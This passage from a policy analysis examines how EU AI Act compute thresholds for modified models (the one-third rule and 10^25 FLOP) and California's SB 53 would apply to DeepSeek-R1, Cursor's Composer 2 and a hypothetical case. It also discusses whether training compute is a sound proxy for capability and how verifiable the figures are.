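| Case | Original model | Added training, relative to the original | More than one third? | Total | More than 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
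| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 5% | No | about 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Composer 2 | 6 × 10^24 | about 300% | Yes | 2.4 × 10^25 | No |
| Invented case | 9.5 × 10^25 | about 11% | No | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

The European test would not apply to R1, because DeepSeek also trained the base. If another company had done the same training on V3-Base, it would have needed about six times as many GPU-hours to reach a third of the base's total. The multiple would be higher in FLOP, because reinforcement learning does less arithmetic per hour. If R1-Zero counted as a teacher model, its 101,000 GPU-hours would be left out, and the rest of R1's training would come to about 1.7% of the base's GPU-hours.

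Composer 2's added training was about nine times the threshold. It would probably still exceed the threshold if Cursor's shares referred to GPU-hours, since even in the extreme case considered earlier, Cursor's training would make up 30% of the total FLOP, or 43% of the base model's. Leaving out rollouts could matter more. If all of Cursor's training had been reinforcement learning, with 89% of the FLOP used for generation, the countable part would be 33% of the base model's compute, almost exactly at the threshold. The actual figure would be higher because Cursor also did continued pretraining, all of which counts.

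If Cursor is the provider, Composer 2 may also count as a model with systemic risk. To decide this, the EU adds up compute much as California does, including the compute used to train any existing weights the developer started from. Composer 2's estimated total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, while the compute for Kimi K2.5's base is below it. Cursor could reply that the model's abilities do not match those of the most advanced models, but it would have to provide evidence. It could also argue that a coding model is too specialized to be general-purpose, though the Commission counts code as text, and Composer 2 starts from a general model.

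When the European Commission issued the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold, and its *General FAQ* describes companies that do as exceptional. Composer 2 came out eight months after the guidelines, and the chess study suggests that modifications that large could become common. A company following the study's fitted split would use 25% to 39% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which could put it above or below the threshold.

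### Does compute measure the right thing?

A small amount of training can change a model a great deal. R1-Zero's fivefold gain on AIME took less than 4% as many GPU-hours as training its base model, and most people would call that a significant change in capability. A larger modification can matter less, for example if a company uses it to train a narrow skill.

The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It may add benchmarks later, and it can already designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its compute. The one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change, so a smaller modification could in principle make a company a provider. But the FAQ says that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, which makes the figure sound more like a fixed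 rule.

The Commission also argues that a modification of this size will probably have used a lot of new data, which would justify the documentation and copyright duties. This argument is reasonable for continued pretraining but much less so for reinforcement learning, where the model generates most of the text it trains on. The longest ScaleRL run took 100,000 GPU-hours but used only about 53,000 problems. Compute is therefore becoming a less reliable indicator of how much outside data a company has added.

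California's legislators narrowed their bill in response to its opponents, partly by dropping models below the compute threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The final law states that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Its defenders can fairly say that it is meant to cover only the most advanced models and to avoid burdening smaller companies.

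Outsiders usually cannot check the figures. Cursor's ratio for Composer 2 became public through a social media post, and the model's estimated total depends on what Moonshot published about Kimi. The AI Office can request a provider's technical documentation, which includes the computing resources used, but the provider does not have to publish it. The fallback thresholds help a company that lacks the original figure, but they don't let the public verify a company's claim to have stayed below a third. California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

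Several small modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn each increase a model's training compute by 30%, each adds less than a third of the compute used to train the model it received, but the final model has had 2.2 times as much compute as the original. The guidelines do not say whether later companies should measure their changes against the first model or the one they received. The Commission's main defense is that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and account for them when it assesses systemic risk. This argument is stronger for a single modification than for a series made by companies the original provider may never have heard of.

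A series of modifications could also take a model past 10^25 FLOP with no company clearly required to report it. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 28%. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the original model stayed below the systemic-risk threshold and the modification used less than a third of the base model's compute. The Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if the change was significant in other ways. California's law would count every addition toward the total, but it would place duties on the later company only if the earlier companies' compute counted as its own.
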